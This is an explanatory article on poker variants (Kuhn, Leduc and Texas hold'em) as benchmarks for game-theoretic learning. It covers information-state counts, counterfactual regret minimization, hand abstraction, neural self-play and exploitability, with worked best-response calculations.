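# Poker as a Benchmark for Learning in Hidden-Information Games Without Hand-Built State Abstraction

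## Poker variants and the ideas needed to read the results

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on the strength of cards that their opponents cannot see. Game theorists began to analyse simplified versions of it in the first half of the twentieth century, and since the 2000s computer scientists have used it as a standard test for programs that must act on incomplete information. For years the strongest programs depended on state abstraction, a hand-built grouping of similar hands that shrinks the game before any computation starts. Researchers later studied whether a program could learn from the hands it plays without this grouping. The evidence is a set of scores on a few poker games, the smallest with three cards and the largest with a full deck.

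### What poker tests

Many early plans for game-playing machines concerned chess or checkers, where both players see the whole board. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, traces that interest to Charles Babbage and Alan Turing, and contrasts it with the preference of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, for games of deception. Von Neumann once remarked, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception." According to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, he and the French mathematician Émile Borel studied poker because they wanted a mathematical reason for bluffing, which means betting on a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with a stronger hand gives up.

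A poker player faces a randomly shuffled deck, hidden cards, and an opponent whose way of playing is not known in advance. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling et al., 2012; first published in 2005) adds two difficulties that matter when scoring a program. When a player folds (gives up the hand), the opponent does not see that player's cards. Luck also affects the winnings so much that a short match is a poor measure of skill. Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and theory provides an exact standard of good play for such games.

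Poker can also be scaled down. A researcher can reduce the deck, the betting rounds and the permitted bets until an ordinary computer can solve the game exactly, while keeping hidden cards, chance and bluffing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) gives this balance as the reason small poker games serve as benchmarks. Larger games are used too. An annual competition between poker programs began in 2006 with two-player Texas hold'em, and Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* records five entrants. Researchers still use the small games. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues used a language model to search for better game-solving algorithms, and two of the four games on which they tuned the search were small poker variants.

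### Four games and their sizes

Kuhn completely solved the smallest variant in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw one card from a deck of three. Later authors use the Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. A player facing a bet can call, by matching it, or fold. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the higher one wins the pot. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, there are thirty possible hands.

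Leduc poker, also called Leduc hold'em, uses six cards, with three ranks in each of two suits. Southey and colleagues designed it to keep the strategic elements of full poker in a game of manageable size. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a card that both players share, and a second round follows. Each round allows one bet and one raise, which matches the bet and adds another. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, so a player can lose at most 13 chips. A private card that pairs the shared card wins. If neither player has a pair, the higher private card wins.

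The size of such a game is usually measured by its number of information states. An information state is everything a player has seen so far, including their own cards, the public cards and the betting. Game theorists call it an information set because it covers all the situations the player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has 12, since a player can hold any of three cards at each of four decision points. Published figures for Leduc poker differ. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) list 936 in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Bowling and colleagues give 288, and *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) gives 144 per player.

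The game is the same in all three cases, as counting by hand shows. A Leduc betting round has six decision points and five ways to end without a fold. In the first round, six possible private cards at six decision points make 36 states. In the second round, five earlier betting histories, six decision points, six private cards and five possible shared cards make 900, for a total of 936. Because suits never affect who wins, the states can also be counted by rank alone, which gives 18 in the first round and 270 in the second, for a total of 288, or 144 per player. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, counts 1,398 using a formalism that also defines information states for a player waiting for a turn.

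Texas hold'em, which people play for money, uses a 52-card deck. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river) are then dealt, with more betting after each step. The player who can form the best poker hand from private and shared cards wins. In limit hold'em, every bet has a set size and each round allows at most four bets. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the information states in the two-player limit game by multiplying card combinations by betting histories. On the river, a player can hold 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and shared cards, and 5,670 betting histories lead to a decision. The river therefore accounts for about 3.186×10¹⁴ of the game's 3.194×10¹⁴ information states.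 An observer who saw both hands would distinguish 3.162×10¹⁷ situations.

No-limit hold'em uses the same cards as limit hold'em, but a player may bet any whole amount from a minimum up to their remaining stack. The resulting betting tree is too large to traverse. Johanson observed that the legal bets depend only on the chips left, the bet to match and whether a check is possible, so he counted how many histories reach each such combination, round by round. For the version the annual competition adopted in 2010, with blinds of 50 and 100 dollars and stacks of 20,000, the computation took nearly two days and gave 6.375×10¹⁶¹ information states.

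That number depends heavily on how finely the chips are divided. In 2009 the competition used blinds of 1 and 2 dollars and stacks of 400, which is the same depth of 200 big blinds, but that game has about 1.389×10⁴⁸ information states. Dividing the same stack into finer units therefore adds more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Johanson doubted that a program gains much by distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar bet when the stack is 20,000. Stack depth also varies between studies. *NashPG* (2025) counts states for stacks of 100 big blinds and rounds chip amounts to the nearest twelfth of a big blind, so its "no-limit hold'em" is a different game from Johanson's.

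| Game | Deck | Betting rounds | Bets | Information states | After merging hands that differ only in suit labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | 3 | 1 | one bet of 1 chip | 12 | 12 |
| Leduc | 6 | 2 | two per round, of 2 then 4 chips | 936 | 288 |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 52 | 4 | four per round, fixed sizes | 3.194×10¹⁴ | 1.380×10¹³ |
| No-limit Texas hold'em (2010 competition rules) | 52 | 4 | any whole dollar up to 20,000 | 6.375×10¹⁶¹ | 2.755×10¹⁶⁰ |

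The games in the table's second and third rows differ in size by about eleven orders of magnitude. Games of intermediate size include Rhode Island hold'em, which has 3.94 million information states after merging, and a two-round no-limit game proposed by Johanson, which has a 20-card deck and about 3 billion information states before merging. Neither has become as common a benchmark as Leduc.

### Policies and equilibrium in Kuhn poker

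In Kuhn poker, the first player may hold the Queen, check, and then face a bet. The opponent has either the Jack or the King, and a call wins two chips against the Jack but loses two against the King. Both cases belong to a single information state, so the player has to act the same way in both.

The definition assumes perfect recall: players never forget what they have seen or done. The first player who faces that bet, for example, remembers having checked. The same information state therefore cannot come up twice in one hand, and several learning algorithms depend on this. Schmid explains that without perfect recall, even a best reply to a known opponent becomes complicated to define and compute, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

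A policy, called a strategy in game theory, gives the probability of each action at each information state. A policy for Kuhn poker can be written as twelve probabilities, one for betting or calling at each information state. A deterministic policy sets each of these probabilities to 0 or 1. Kuhn counts 27 distinct deterministic policies for the first player and 64 for the second. Bowling and colleagues report more than 10⁸⁶ for Leduc.

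A best response is the policy that wins the most against a given opponent policy. When the opponent's policy is fixed, its choices are chance events with known probabilities, like the deal, so finding a best response is an ordinary optimisation problem. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same expected result, called the value of the game, and a player using an equilibrium policy can expect at least that value against any opponent. A player who uses equilibrium policies and plays both seats equally often therefore cannot lose on average. Equilibrium policies do not give this guarantee in games with three or more players.

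### Why the worst card must bet sometimes

In Kuhn poker, a player facing a bet should always fold the Jack, which always loses, and call with the King, which always wins. Kuhn solved for the remaining choices. The second player has exactly one equilibrium policy. After a check, this player always bets the King, never bets the Queen, and bets the Jack one time in three. When facing a bet, the player calls with the Queen one time in three. The first player has infinitely many equilibrium policies, one for each probability g, from 0 to 1, of opening with a bet on the King. For a given g, the first player opens with a bet on the Jack with probability g/3, always checks the Queen, and calls a later bet with the Queen with probability (1 + g)/3.

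Bluffing with the Jack one time in three makes calling and folding equally good for a first player who holds the Queen. Suppose that after a check the second player always bets the King and bets the Jack with probability b. The Jack and King were equally likely at the deal, so when the first player faces a bet, the odds of Jack against King are b to 1. Folding loses the one-chip ante. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for an average of (2b − 2)/(1 + b). This equals −1, the result of folding, when b = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player should always fold the Queen; if more often, the first player should always call.

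Neither of those replies is stable, because the second player can adjust to exploit it. In the simplest case, g = 0, the first player always opens with a check. A second player with the Jack loses one chip by checking behind. If the first player folds every Queen, a bluff loses 2 to the King and wins 1 from the Queen, an average loss of half a chip, so the second player should always bluff with the Jack. If the first player calls with every Queen, a bluff always loses 2, so the second player should never bluff. A bluff loses one chip on average, the same as a check, only if the first player calls with the Queen one time in three. The second player then has no reason to switch to always bluffing or never bluffing.

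With these two policies the first player's average results over the six deals are:

- Jack against Queen: −1
- Jack against King: −1
- Queen against Jack: +2/3
- Queen against King: −4/3
- King against Jack: +4/3
- King against Queen: +1

They add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives the value Kuhn found, −1/18 of a chip per hand, which means the second player has the advantage.

Kuhn's payoff matrix also shows how much a player can lose by departing from equilibrium. A second player who follows the equilibrium but never bets the Jack loses 1/18 of a chip per hand against a best response, instead of winning 1/18. One who always bets the Jack loses 1/6. Every deterministic policy, in either seat, loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand against a best response.

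A game without hidden information, such as chess, always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a learning program that settles on the single best-looking action in each situation cannot solve even three-card poker. The first player in that game has many equilibrium strategies, so checking a learned policy against one textbook answer is useless. Researchers instead measure how much a perfect opponent would win from the policy, which they call its exploitability.

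### Learning from played hands, and counterfactual regret

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error. It observes its situation, draws an action from its policy and later receives a reward, which in poker is the number of chips won or lost at the end of the hand. Some methods estimate the expected reward of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly to raise the expected reward. In large games, a neural network represents the estimates or the policy, so that experience in one situation carries over to similar ones. Poker complicates learning because the agent must act on its information state without seeing the true state of the game, and because its opponent may also be learning, which keeps changing the best response.

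Many of the agents tested on poker are model-free. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for agents that have no exact description of the game to plan ahead with and learn purely from their own experience, without an explicit model of the environment or the other players. This excludes Libratus and DeepStack, two programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, because both looked ahead with a perfect model of the rules. It also excludes learning methods that return to a point in the middle of a hand and try every action from there, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, requires an exact simulator. A model-free agent tries one action at each decision and sees one outcome per hand, so its estimates are much noisier.

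Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, is the main method that works with the full rules, and many learning agents borrow from it. It starts both players on a uniform policy and plays them against each other over many iterations. At each information state I it computes a value v(I, a) for every action a: the expected winnings from taking a there, weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to I. The regret of a is v(I, a) minus v(I), the value of following the current policy. CFR adds up these regrets over all iterations into a running total R(I, a), and a rule known as regret matching turns the totals into the next policy:

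$$\pi(I,a)=\frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R(I,b),0)}$$

If checking has a total of 4 and betting a total of 2, the player checks with probability 2/3. An action with a negative total gets probability zero, unless no total is positive, in which case the player chooses uniformly. The current policy may not converge, but in two-player zero-sum games the average of all the policies so far, each weighted by how likely the player was to reach I under it, approaches a Nash equilibrium. Basic CFR visits every branch of the game tree in every iteration. Monte Carlo versions sample parts of the tree instead, and the variant that samples one played hand at a time can run model-free. Its estimates are very noisy because it divides each result by the probability of having sampled it.

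CFR stores two numbers, a total regret and an average probability, for every action at every information state. Johanson calculated that limit hold'em would need 523 terabytes of memory, even after merging equivalent hands. Bowling and colleagues reduced this to under 11 terabytes with a faster variant of CFR, less precise numbers and compression, and essentially solved the game in 2015. For the 2010 no-limit game, the same calculation gives about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes, where one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

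## State abstraction, and what learning without it means

Until 2015, limit hold'em was too large for CFR to solve directly. Programmers therefore merged similar situations until the game fit in memory, ran CFR on the reduced game, and converted the resulting policy into decisions in the real game. Johanson calls this the abstraction-solving-translation procedure. Most of the top programs in the annual competition used it.

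A programmer can reduce the game by state abstraction or by action abstraction. State abstraction groups poker hands into buckets, and the program plays one policy for all the hands in a bucket. Action abstraction removes some of the legal bets. Limit hold'em needs only state abstraction because its bet sizes are fixed, while programs for no-limit hold'em usually used both.

### Grouping hands

No suit outranks another in hold'em, so before the flop the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades. Merging such hands is a lossless abstraction, since an equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the real one. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts 169 classes among the 1,326 possible starting hands and 2,428,287,420 classes on the river. There are only 24 ways to rename four suits, so this kind of merging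 cannot shrink a game by more than a factor of 24. In limit hold'em it achieves about 23, which leaves 1.38×10¹³ information states. The largest poker-like game solved by 2013 had 88 billion information states.

Programmers therefore turned to lossy abstraction, which merges hands that an ideal player would treat differently. How well this works depends on how they measure similarity. A common early measure was hand strength, which on the river is the probability that a hand beats a randomly drawn opposing hand. In earlier rounds, expected hand strength averages this probability over all the ways the remaining shared cards could fall. Programmers could then sort the hands by this number and cut the list into equal parts.

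A hand's average strength does not show whether the hand can improve. In an example from Johanson, a pair of fours has an expected strength of 0.570 before the flop, and the jack and ten of spades have 0.575, so sorting by expected strength would group them together. But the fours usually finish near their average, while the jack and ten become either strong or weak once the shared cards arrive. Johanson and his co-authors instead drew a histogram of each hand's possible final strengths and measured how much probability they would have to move, and how far, to turn one histogram into another. By this measure, called the earth mover's distance, the fours are 6.2 from the jack and ten but only 3.1 from a pair of sixes. Their second measure used eight averages instead of one, each against a different group of hands the opponent might hold. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted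 the hands into a chosen number of buckets.

The designer must also decide how much a program remembers. If it remembers its bucket from every earlier round, ten buckets per round make 10,000 combinations by the river. An imperfect-recall abstraction drops the earlier buckets and groups all the hands afresh in each round. River buckets take the most memory because so many betting histories lead to the river. In limit hold'em, removing one frees enough memory for 9 extra buckets on the turn, 81 on the flop or 567 before it. Johanson and his co-authors could thus keep all 169 starting-hand classes apart and use 9,000 buckets in each later round, at the same total size as ten remembered buckets per round, about 57.3 million information states. In either design, the average river bucket holds more than 240,000 hands that differ by more than their suits. CFR works well in practice with imperfect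 recall, but nobody has proved that it converges in games of this kind.

### Solving the reduced game and playing the real one

In the second step, CFR runs as before but treats each combination of bucket and betting history as one information state. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the 2011 competition, used a reduced game that still had 5.8 billion information states. In the first two rounds it merged only hands that were identical up to a relabeling of suits, and it used 1.5 million buckets on the turn and 840,000 on the river. Storing a policy for this game takes 20 gigabytes at one byte per probability.

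Translating cards into the reduced game is easy, because the program only looks up the bucket of the hand it holds. Translating bets is harder. In an example from Schmid, the reduced game contains bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips, and the opponent bets 12,000. The program has to treat this as one of the two bets it has a policy for. One rule, from a program in the 2007 competition, picks the bet that is closer as a ratio. Since 12,000 is 1.2 times 10,000, and 15,000 is 1.25 times 12,000, the program rounds down. While it faces the bet, it acts as if the pot were 2,000 chips smaller, so it misjudges the price of calling. If it calls, the gap grows to 4,000, because each player has put in 2,000 chips more than the policy assumes. An opponent who notices can deliberately choose bet sizes that the program translates badly. Later programs used what Schmid calls "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound", blending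 the policies for the two nearest bets.

He supports this with results from local best response, a simple program that is given its opponent's policy, looks a couple of actions ahead and picks the reply with the highest estimated value. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win. They are usually measured in mbb/h, thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h. Three strong no-limit programs from 2014 and 2016 lost between 2,597 and 4,675 mbb/h when local best response checked and called until the turn and only then began to bet.

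A fourth program in the same test could still be exploited through its limited bet sizes, even though it distinguished every hand instead of grouping them. Its policy covered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Local best response lost 536 mbb/h against it when restricted to those options, but won 2,403 mbb/h when it could choose among 56 bet sizes on the turn and river.

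### When a finer grouping makes a policy worse

Programmers generally assumed that a larger reduced game would produce a stronger policy, and competition results seemed to support this. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption in Leduc poker, where they could solve every reduced game exactly and measure the exploitability of the first player's policy without sampling error. They reported exploitability in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. Their card abstractions distinguished shared cards only by whether they made a pair, and the two players could group the private cards differently from each other.

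When both players had Jack, Queen and King in one group, the policy was exploitable for 755.8 millibets. Separating the King for both players lowered this to 272.2. Also separating the Jack from the Queen, which gave both players strictly more information, raised it to 359.9. A reduced game can have many equilibria, so an unlucky choice might have explained the increase. But the order was the same for the least exploitable equilibrium of each reduced game, at 272.2 for the coarser grouping and 357.7 for the finer one.

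Bet sizes produced the same effect. In a no-limit version of Leduc with stacks of 12 chips, a policy from a game that allowed only all-in bets was exploitable for 238.0 millibets. Adding a pot-sized bet raised this to 373.3, and a game with four bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

The mechanism is visible in a game with two choices on each side. This one is part of a slightly larger example by Waugh and colleagues, and the numbers are the row player's winnings:

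| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 |
| Row B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the reduced game contains only row B and column c. The row player plays B, which wins at least 5 in the real game whatever the opponent does. If we refine the reduced game by adding row A, the equilibrium moves to A, because against c, A wins 8 and B wins 5. But in the real game the opponent can answer A with d, and the row player wins nothing. The refinement led to a worse policy because the reduced opponent could not play d. The best policy in the real game plays B eight times in nine and A otherwise, and wins at least 5⅓ on average.

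Waugh and colleagues proved that refining an abstraction does not increase exploitability if the opponent in the reduced game keeps every real option. Their measurements in limit Leduc were consistent with this. With an unrestricted opponent, exploitability fell from 219.3 with one card group to 69.0 with the King separate and 55.2 with all three ranks separate. The result rarely helps in practice, because a game in which even one player keeps every option is usually still too large to solve.

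### How much exploitability a grouping causes

Johanson and his co-authors got around part of this problem for limit hold'em with CFR-BR, an algorithm that trains a player who uses buckets against an opponent who plays a best response in the full game. If the player remembers its earlier buckets, its policy converges to the least exploitable one that the buckets allow. CFR-BR needs repeated passes through the real game, so it suits limit hold'em better than larger games.

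A 2013 study compared twelve abstractions, each with about 57.3 million information states. Policies from ordinary CFR were exploitable for 282 to 358 mbb/h, and policies from CFR-BR for 65 to 106 mbb/h. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the CFR policies' exploitability therefore came from training against an opponent restricted to the same abstraction. Much of the remainder is due to the buckets themselves, and more computation on the same buckets would not remove that part.

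The comparison also showed that the exploitability of a CFR policy is a poor guide to the quality of its abstraction. Two abstractions used the same similarity measures, but one kept earlier buckets and the other discarded them. Their CFR policies were almost equally exploitable, at 282.9 and 282.4 mbb/h respectively, yet the policy that discarded earlier buckets won by 24.8 mbb/h over ten million hands. Their CFR-BR policies differed more in exploitability, at 84.0 and 64.8 mbb/h. Across the whole comparison, every program that discarded earlier buckets beat every program that kept them.

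Using more memory lowers exploitability, but slowly. CFR-BR produced a policy exploitable for 37.2 mbb/h on Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction, which had about a hundred times as many information states as the abstractions in the 2013 comparison. Ordinary CFR's policy for the same abstraction was exploitable for 104.4 mbb/h.

Fu and colleagues identify a limit that extra memory cannot remove. Many later groupings describe a hand only by its possible final results and ignore how it developed in earlier rounds. On the river no cards are left to come, so these groupings use only how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands the player would beat, tie or lose to. Very different hands share the same three counts, which reduces the 2.4 billion classes on the river to 20,687. Adding the classes that the hand belonged to in earlier rounds raises the number to 638,585,633. In a three-round test game,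 a grouping with this history gave policies almost as good as those from lossless merging, and the grouping without it did markedly worse.

This is consistent with the finding that forgetting helps. With 9,000 buckets on the river, a designer does better to use them to distinguish present strength than past strength. Losing the history becomes a limit only when there is room for more buckets than a designer can distinguish by final results alone. Hyperborean could use 840,000 river buckets because its similarity measure for that round kept eight numbers for each hand, one for each group of opposing hands. The limit does apply to the method that Fu and colleagues call the best available and describe as a critical component of DeepStack, Libratus and the six-player program Pluribus.

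### Raw cards and bets as input

A learning program can avoid these decisions by feeding a neural network what the player has seen, card by card and bet by bet. Heinrich and Silver (2016) did this for Leduc and limit hold'em in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, using a method called neural fictitious self-play (NFSP).

For limit hold'em, the input begins with 208 numbers, arranged in four blocks of 52, one block per round. Each number stands for one card of the deck and equals 1 if the player first saw that card in that round, and 0 otherwise. Before the flop, the first block contains two ones and the other three blocks are all zeros. The flop puts three ones in the second block.

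The betting history takes 80 more numbers. Each encodes one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the first player raised on the flop when there had been one raise so far. There are two players, four rounds, five possible raise counts (0 to 4) and two actions, calling and raising, with checks counted as calls and bets as raises, which gives 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 80. Folding needs no entry because a fold ends a two-player hand. The full input is a vector of 288 numbers.

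This vector keeps all the information that matters, but it does not encode that a pair is good, that two spades and two hearts are equivalent, or that a jack and ten can become a straight. The network has to learn which hands are alike from the chips it wins and loses, whereas buckets used to provide that grouping.

For Leduc, the same scheme needs 30 numbers. With two rounds and at most two raises in each, the betting history takes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24, which leaves six for the cards. Two blocks for six distinct cards would take twelve, so the Leduc encoding must record only rank, with three numbers for the private card and three for the shared one. It therefore already merges the suits. This merging is lossless, but it reduces the number of different information states the network receives from 936 to 288.

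### Degrees of doing without domain knowledge

Authors who report learning "without domain knowledge" may mean any of the following:

- **No card grouping.** The program can play every hand differently, except perhaps hands that differ only in suit.
- **No action abstraction.** The program can make every legal bet.
- **No engineered features.** The network receives cards and bets, and no calculated quantities such as hand strength.
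- **No access to the rules.** The program is model-free, learning from played hands alone.

A program can meet some of these conditions without the others. The 2015 solution of limit hold'em merged only hands that differ by a relabeling of suits and removed no bets, but CFR needed the complete rules to compute it. Deep CFR, which stores CFR's regrets in a neural network, takes raw cards as input but, like CFR, is not model-free. The table compares some of the main systems on these conditions. Its last column covers only how a program computes or learns its policy, because every program must at least know which actions are legal.

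| System | Game | Card grouping | Bets removed | Engineered card features | Uses the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2011) | Limit hold'em | Turn and river | None | Yes | Yes |
| CFR solution (2015) | Limit hold'em | Suits only | None | No | Yes |
| The "full cards" program in Schmid's comparison | No-limit hold'em | None | All but pot-sized and all-in | No | Yes |
| Libratus | No-limit hold'em | In its precomputed policy | Most sizes | Yes | Yes |
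| DeepStack | No-limit hold'em | In the input to its value network | Most sizes, when looking ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Deep CFR | Limit games | None | None | No | Yes |
| NFSP | Leduc | Suits only | None | No | No |
| NFSP | Limit hold'em | None | None | No | No |
| AlphaHoldem | No-limit hold'em | None | All but a short list | No | No |

"None" in the fourth column is no achievement in a limit game, because the rules fix the bet sizes. Every no-limit program in the table removes most of the legal bets, as does VRPO, a more recent learning program. A no-limit program can therefore use no card grouping and still have the weakness that local best response exploited in the "full cards" program.

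### Why researchers value the absence of abstraction

Heinrich and Silver argue that expert knowledge takes time and money to acquire, that people's assumptions can be irrational, and that a program built on poor knowledge is limited by it. They also have in mind other contests with hidden information, such as airport and network security, energy trading and traffic control. Few of these have experts who could say which situations are alike.

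The argument that learning without hand-built abstraction saves human effort is weaker for poker than it sounds, because algorithms were already doing much of the grouping by 2013. Johanson and his co-authors used k-means to sort the hands and chose only the similarity measures and the number of buckets per round. Those choices still took years of experience. The Alberta team had used its best techniques in competition since 2010 but published them only in 2013. Learning from raw input also took human effort. Heinrich and Silver tuned their Leduc agent by hand, and for limit hold'em they tried nine configurations of network and training settings. This kind of tuning applies to neural networks in general and is easier to reuse in another game than a measure of hand strength.

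The limits a grouping imposes are better documented. Among the 2013 abstractions that remembered earlier buckets, even the best was exploitable for 84.0 mbb/h after CFR-BR. Heinrich and Silver report that expert players usually win 40 to 60 mbb/h in high-stakes online games, so a perfect opponent would gain more from the buckets alone than experts normally win. A network that takes raw input has no bucket boundaries set in advance.

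The network still has a limited number of weights, which force it to treat many information states alike. It therefore learns its own abstraction, and nobody can inspect its groups the way they can inspect a list of buckets. The two-by-two example above applies whether the designer or the network imposes the restriction. Two networks that train against each other could also, in principle, learn to exploit gaps in each other's play that a stronger opponent would not have. The network's advantage over hand-built buckets is that training can change which situations it separates.

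Poker experiments provide little evidence about transfer to games without experts, since Heinrich and Silver wrote their encoding for poker, with its betting rounds and limit on raises. The general approach of listing what the player has observed and what everyone has done is easier to carry to another game than hand strength is. The formal model of Fu and colleagues shows why, as it covers only games in which the cards can be separated from the players' actions and a final ranking of the hands decides who wins. A contest between a security patrol and an intruder has no obvious equivalent of a strong hand.

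### Weights against information states

How much a network has to generalize depends on the size of the game relative to the network. For Leduc, Heinrich and Silver started with one hidden layer of 64 units between the 30 inputs and three outputs, one per action. Counting one bias per unit, this network has 30 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 3 + 3 = 2,179 weights. The game has 936 information states, which the network receives as 288 distinct inputs.

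A simple table would be much smaller than the network. Each player has 144 information states after suits are merged. The policy needs one probability in each state with two legal actions and two in each state with three, which makes 192 numbers per player. NFSP trains a separate agent for each seat, so the network that represents one player's policy has more than eleven times as many weights as the table would have entries. This does not prove that the network has memorized the game, but a good score in Leduc cannot show that it has learned to generalize. Learning without buckets is also a minor achievement in Leduc, because ordinary equilibrium computation does not need them there. Waugh and colleagues added abstraction to the game only to study the harm it causes.

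The limit hold'em network has hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 1,024 and 512 units. With 288 inputs and three outputs, it has 1,872,387 weights. The game has about 170 million information states for every weight. Merging states that differ only by a relabelling of suits reduces this to about 7.4 million, and splitting the states between the two seats halves that. The abstracted games of 2013 had about thirty times as many information states as the network has weights.

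| | Leduc | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Length of input | 30 | 288 |
| Weights in one network | 2,179 | 1,872,387 |
| Information states | 936 | 3.194×10¹⁴ |
| Information states after merging suits | 288 | 1.380×10¹³ |
| Merged information states per weight | 0.13 | 7.4 million |

In limit hold'em, the network cannot store a separate decision for each situation and will see almost none of the river situations twice during training, so it has to play new hands like similar ones it has seen. Replacing the table with a learned function does not always save memory. Schmid points out that regression CFR, a 2015 method that used regression trees, had to keep a dataset substantially larger than the full game. NFSP trained on limited memories of its own play, and its limit hold'em policy lost by 14 to 52 mbb/h to the three best programs of the 2014 competition.

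## Scoring self-play by exploitability

An agent's winnings in self-play do not show whether it is improving. The agent loses in one seat every chip it wins in the other, so its average result against itself is zero, whether it plays at random or perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock draws every game against itself but loses every game to a program that always plays paper.

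Beating earlier versions of itself is weak evidence that a program has improved. A program that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its previous version at every step but ends where it started. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary learning algorithms tend to cycle like this when they train in self-play on games with hidden information, and can end with policies that are as exploitable as possible.

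The result in a single seat can also mislead. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium policy, except that it never bluffs with the Jack. Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing and checking with the Jack have the same expected value, so the policy's score in that seat matches the equilibrium value, although a best response would beat it.

Researchers therefore score a policy by its exploitability, which is measured against a perfect counter-player. This opponent knows how likely the policy is to take each action in each information state but does not see the policy's cards.

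### NashConv and exploitability

Write π for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, and u_i(π) for player i's average winnings when both players follow them. Let b₁ be a best response to π₂, and b₂ a best response to π₁. NashConv adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other player stays put:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)=\big[u_1(b_1,\pi_2)-u_1(\pi)\big]+\big[u_2(\pi_1,b_2)-u_2(\pi)\big]$$

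In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁(π) and u₂(π) cancel, which leaves only the winnings of the two best responses. Exploitability is half of the total:

$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)}{2}=\frac{u_1(b_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,b_2)}{2}$$

Exploitability is the average result of a perfect counter-player who takes each seat half the time. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some games score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so the payoffs add up to a constant instead of zero. For these games, *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard library of games and learning algorithms, adds the counter-player's results from the two seats and subtracts that constant before halving.

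### Working out a best response

Once one player's policy is fixed, a program can find the best response by working back from the ends of the game. In the procedure Johanson describes, the program walks down the tree of the responding player's information states and keeps a reach probability for each hand the opponent could hold. This is the chance that the opponent was dealt that hand and then took all the actions seen so far. When the opponent acts, the program multiplies each reach probability by the fixed policy's probability of taking that action with that hand.

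At the end of a hand, the program multiplies the entry for each opponent holding by the payoff against that holding and adds up the results. As it moves back up the tree, it adds the values of the branches where the opponent or the deal decides, and takes the largest value where the counter-player decides. The value at the top of the tree is what the best response wins.

In this example, the opponent plays Kuhn poker by choosing between the two legal actions at random with equal probability. The counter-player acts first and holds the Queen. The opponent has the Jack or the King, so the list of probabilities for those two cards starts as (1/2, 1/2).

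- **Betting.** The opponent folds half the time with either card. The list becomes (1/4, 1/4), and a payoff of +1 in both cases gives 1/2. The opponent otherwise calls, also with (1/4, 1/4), and the payoffs of +2 and −2 cancel. Betting is worth 1/2.
- **Checking.** If the opponent also checks, the payoffs of +1 and −1 cancel. If the opponent bets, calling gives +2 and −2, which again cancel, while folding loses one chip in both cases and gives −1/2. The counter-player calls, and checking is worth 0.

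The program must sum each action's value over the opponent's possible cards before it takes the largest total. If it chose an action separately for each card, it would call when the opponent bets with a Jack and fold when the opponent bets with a King, and the branch where the opponent bets would be worth 1/4 instead of 0. A player would have to see the opponent's card to win that much.

The same steps give the values for the other cards and the other seat. In the second seat, the counter-player's best reply to a check is always to bet, and its best reply to a bet is to fold the Jack and call with the Queen or King.

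| Counter-player's card | First seat: bet | First seat: check | Second seat: opponent checked | Second seat: opponent bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Queen | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| King | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

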